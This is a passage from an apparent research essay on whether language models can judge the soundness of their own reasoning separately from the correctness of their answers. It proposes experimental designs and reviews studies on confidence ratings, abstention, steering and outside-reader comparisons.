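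A direct test would ask a model about its reasoning and its answer separately, in cases where one can be right and the other wrong. The task from the last section, estimating a tank's volume from readings that may be faulty, would work. After the model has answered, the experimenter adds one line giving the supplier's figure for the volume and how often such figures are right. This gives the model independent evidence about its answer but no new information about its steps. Without the line, the model would be in the same position as the measurer who hasn't been told about the misprinted tape.

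The experimenter needs equal numbers of all four combinations of sound or flawed reasoning with a right or wrong answer. Flawed reasoning with a right answer will be the hardest to collect, and questions with few options are one source of it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks models to choose between two candidates, and separately tests the two facts that bear on the choice. For one DeepSeek configuration, only 62 per cent of the right choices came with correct answers on both facts. The rest don't all involve flawed reasoning, because a model that can rule out one candidate doesn't need to know about the other. People would therefore still have to label the reasoning.

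The ratings would then work like this:

1. Save the conversation just after the supplier's figure and make two copies.
2. In one copy, ask: "From 0 to 100, how likely is it that your steps were valid and complete, given what you knew when you took them?"
3. In the other, ask: "From 0 to 100, how likely is it that your answer is within 2 per cent of the true volume?"
4. Repeat both with the opposite wording, asking how likely it is that the steps contain a flaw or that the answer is wrong.
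5. For some cases, ask both questions in one conversation, in each order, to measure how much the first reply affects the second.

Separate copies matter because a model that has just written "90" may repeat it for the next rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues always asked for confidence last so that it couldn't influence the other ratings, but those ratings could still influence confidence. When they had four models rate one thing at a time, the competence ratings hardly changed (agreement was 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical). The risk may therefore be small, but questions about soundness and correctness are easier to confuse than questions about effort and confidence. Replacing numbers with phrases such as "to a large extent" had a bigger effect, with agreement of 0.72 to 0.95, so the experiment should vary the scale too.

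Both questions also have to come at the same point, or a difference between the ratings might only reflect what the model had learned in between.

Here are invented average ratings for a model that keeps the two judgments apart:

| | Process rating | Result rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process, right answer | 85 | 90 |
| Sound process, wrong answer | 80 | 50 |
| Flawed process, right answer | 50 | 85 |
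| Flawed process, wrong answer | 45 | 40 |

The effect of the process on a rating is the average for the two sound cases minus the average for the two flawed ones. For the process rating, it is

(85 + 80) ÷ 2 − (50 + 45) ÷ 2 = 82.5 − 47.5 = 35

The effect of the answer is the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones:

(85 + 50) ÷ 2 − (80 + 45) ÷ 2 = 67.5 − 62.5 = 5

For the result rating, the same calculation gives a process effect of 70 − 62.5 = 7.5 and an answer effect of 87.5 − 45 = 42.5. Each rating depends mostly on what it is meant to judge. Flawed work is a reason to doubt an answer, so the process effect of 7.5 on the result rating isn't a fault. The answer effect of 5 on the process rating is harder to defend, because the model has access to all of its steps.

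Now suppose that the result ratings are the same but the process ratings, in table order, are 85, 50, 80 and 45. The process effect on the process rating is then 5 and the answer effect is 35. Both ratings depend mainly on the answer, so asking about the steps adds almost no information.

A researcher who used a natural mix of cases could easily miss the difference between the two models. Only 100 of the last section's 1,000 invented traces were mismatched. With that mix, the model that judges its reasoning and its answer separately would rate sound work 39 points higher than flawed work on average. The model whose ratings follow the answer would rate sound work 30 points higher, which would also look like good evidence of a sense of soundness.

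The two mismatched cases are the most informative to compare. In the table, the sound process with a wrong answer gets the higher process rating (80 against 50), and the flawed process with a right answer gets the higher result rating (85 against 50). Because the order reverses, the ratings can't both simply rise with one general impression of quality. If they did, they would put the two cases in the same order, however differently the model used the two scales.

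Separate ratings of its reasoning and its answer wouldn't show that the model had formed two judgments before anyone asked. It might reread its text for each question and work out an answer then. Testing whether the information was already there requires probes that read the model's hidden states before the request.

The experiment can't show an effect on a rating that never changes. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 for numerical confidence on one set of questions, more than 98 per cent of its ratings were 100. Using the probability the model gives to "yes" or "no" instead would help. The result rating also has to respond to the evidence about the answer, and it may not. Kumaran ran a similar two-by-two analysis on four models that don't reason before answering, crossing whether an answer was right with whether the model later stood by it. Standing by the answer accounted for 11 to 48 per cent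 of the remaining variation in one kind of verbal rating, and being right accounted for at most 5 per cent. If a model can't detect its wrong answers, both ratings will have a small answer effect, and the experiment won't show much about whether the two ratings are separate.

### Manipulations borrowed from psychology

The same pair of questions can be used with manipulations that psychologists developed for people, such as revealing the outcome afterwards. A model could choose between a certain payment and a gamble with stated odds, explain its choice, and then learn whether the gamble won or lost. The experimenter would draw the result at random and give different results to different copies of the conversation. Any difference in how the copies rate their reasoning would be outcome bias, which people show even when they think outcomes shouldn't count. This would be a cleaner test than giving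 models a false official answer to a physics problem, as Yeadon and colleagues did, because a randomly drawn result is no evidence about the reasoning.

Another manipulation changes only ease. People take speed as a sign that an answer is right, but a model doesn't experience waiting for its own next token, so the experimenter needs another way to vary fluency. They could reword the steps to use less probable tokens while keeping them just as clear, and have independent readers confirm that the argument hasn't changed. The model's ratings of its reasoning and of its confidence in the answer should both stay the same. If both fall, they share a cue that is unrelated to soundness or correctness. Adding "hmm" or "wait" doesn't isolate ease as well, because hesitation in a trace can be real evidence of difficulty.

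The experimenter could also disguise who wrote the work, as Trouche and colleagues did with people. The model would see the same trace presented once as its own and once as another model's, in the same position and with the same wording. The human participants only chose between answers, but the model would rate the process and the result separately, which would show whether the disguise changes its view of the argument or of the answer. If the disguise lowers the process rating of flawed work but not the result rating, that would suggest the model is lenient specifically about its own steps. If it lowers the ratings of sound work just as much, the model is only harsher towards others.

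### An outside reader

A model might rate its work accurately from the reasoning trace alone, without any information that another reader lacks. *Privileged access* means having information about one's own thinking that an observer couldn't get from the same outward evidence. Steyvers and Peters describe it as what separates metacognition from inferring other people's mental states. The natural test is to give the trace to a different model and see whether it rates the work as accurately.

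Podolak and Verma (2025) tested a model's stated confidence in its answers in *Read Your Own Mind*. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 factual and mathematical questions, and made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its confidence was barely informative with no reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.56, but this rose to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. On the factual questions, longer reasoning made the confidence more useful without making the answers more accurate.

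Podolak and Verma then had GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning and predict DeepSeek's answer. They treated a trace as more uncertain when GPT-4o-mini spread its predictions more evenly over different answers. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty, and that its confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down.

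The result is good evidence that most of the useful information was in the text, but it doesn't establish the stronger conclusion. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, and DeepSeek and the reader may each have had information the other lacked. Combining the scores would have tested this. With 270 questions, each AUROC could also easily be off by 0.04. A model can also have a signal that it doesn't express when asked. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's ratings of short answers were informative even though it had no written reasoning to summarise.

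For process confidence, an outside reader would answer both questions about each trace, and the experimenter would compare its ratings with the labels for soundness and correctness. The reader's skill is a complication, because a strong reader could beat a model with privileged access and a weak one could lose to a model without it. Having two models rate each other's work as well as their own largely removes this problem:

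self-advantage = average score on own work − average score on the other's work

Suppose model A detects flaws with an AUROC of 0.80 in its own traces and 0.74 in B's, while B scores 0.70 on its own and 0.72 on A's. The self-advantage, which is the models' average score on their own traces minus their average on each other's, is (0.80 + 0.70) ÷ 2 − (0.74 + 0.72) ÷ 2 = 0.02. A beats B by 0.08 on A's traces, mostly because A is better at detecting flaws in both models' work, but that gap alone could be mistaken for privileged access. Even a real self-advantage might come from familiarity with one's own style of writing, so the test would be worth repeating on reworded traces.

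A model could still have process confidence even if tests found no privileged access. Someone who rereads their homework to check it is judging their own work, even if a friend could check it just as well.

### Whether the signal guides what a model does

A model could produce sensible ratings that have no bearing on anything else it does, so its choices are useful as a second measure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports the most thorough experiment on this, which tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain (decline to answer).

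The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded its confidence, based on the probabilities it gave the options. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of them, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 69.1 per cent, up from 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At a confidence of 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

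The researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They built the steering vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, half with a large margin between the probability of its answer and the probability of abstaining, and half with a small one. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answer options, and 26.2 per cent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

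The large change in behaviour is convincing, but the 67.1 per cent figure is less informative than it sounds. Gemma chose whichever option was most probable, so moving probability away from "don't answer" is almost the same as changing its decision. The steering vector also came from a contrast that included the probability of abstaining, so it may represent willingness to answer as much as belief that the answer is right.

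In the last phase, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer. GPT-4o followed the instruction, but cautiously. When it was 80 per cent confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a required level of only about 46 per cent. In all four models tested, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at identifying right answers.

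All of this concerns result confidence. Abstaining is a poor test of process confidence, because a model that only has to give an answer can reasonably submit one it trusts for reasons other than its own work. The tank task allows a better test. Before submitting a report, the model could accept a small penalty to either recheck its steps or take a reading from a new instrument. Both the explanation and the volume would earn marks. A new reading is the better choice when the work is sound but the supplier's figure contradicts it, and rechecking is better when the work is flawed but the figure supports it. If the process rating predicts rechecking among cases with the same result rating, that is some evidence that the model uses the distinction. Steering along the soundness direction could then test whether that direction causally affects the choice.

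A model's self-ratings can be informative without affecting its behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models abstain on hard tasks after prompting them to consider how much effort each task would take. Claude's accuracy on the questions it answered was 39.4 per cent with this prompt, 35.2 per cent when it was prompted to consider its confidence instead, and 32.2 per cent when it could abstain but received neither prompt. Gemini's ratings before the task also became more informative, but it hardly ever abstained, so they made almost no difference.

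*Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested nine open models that had reasoned about a question and were about to either answer it or call a tool for help. It left the reasoning unchanged and added one sentence at the end, either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." Models called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

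The added sentence was unrelated to how well the model had reasoned, so a model that could judge its own work well would have followed it selectively, calling for help mainly on questions it couldn't answer alone. The models mostly didn't do this. A median of 42 per cent of the changed decisions matched what the model could do unaided, only 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been made at random. Saxena and Upadhyay note that a model that followed the sentence every time would also do no better than chance on this measure, but most of these models followed it far less often than that.

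A model that has just written "my steps are probably flawed" may recheck them because that sentence is in the conversation, whatever led the model to write it. The model should therefore choose whether to recheck its steps or take a new reading in a copy of the conversation that leaves out its ratings of its reasoning and its answer.
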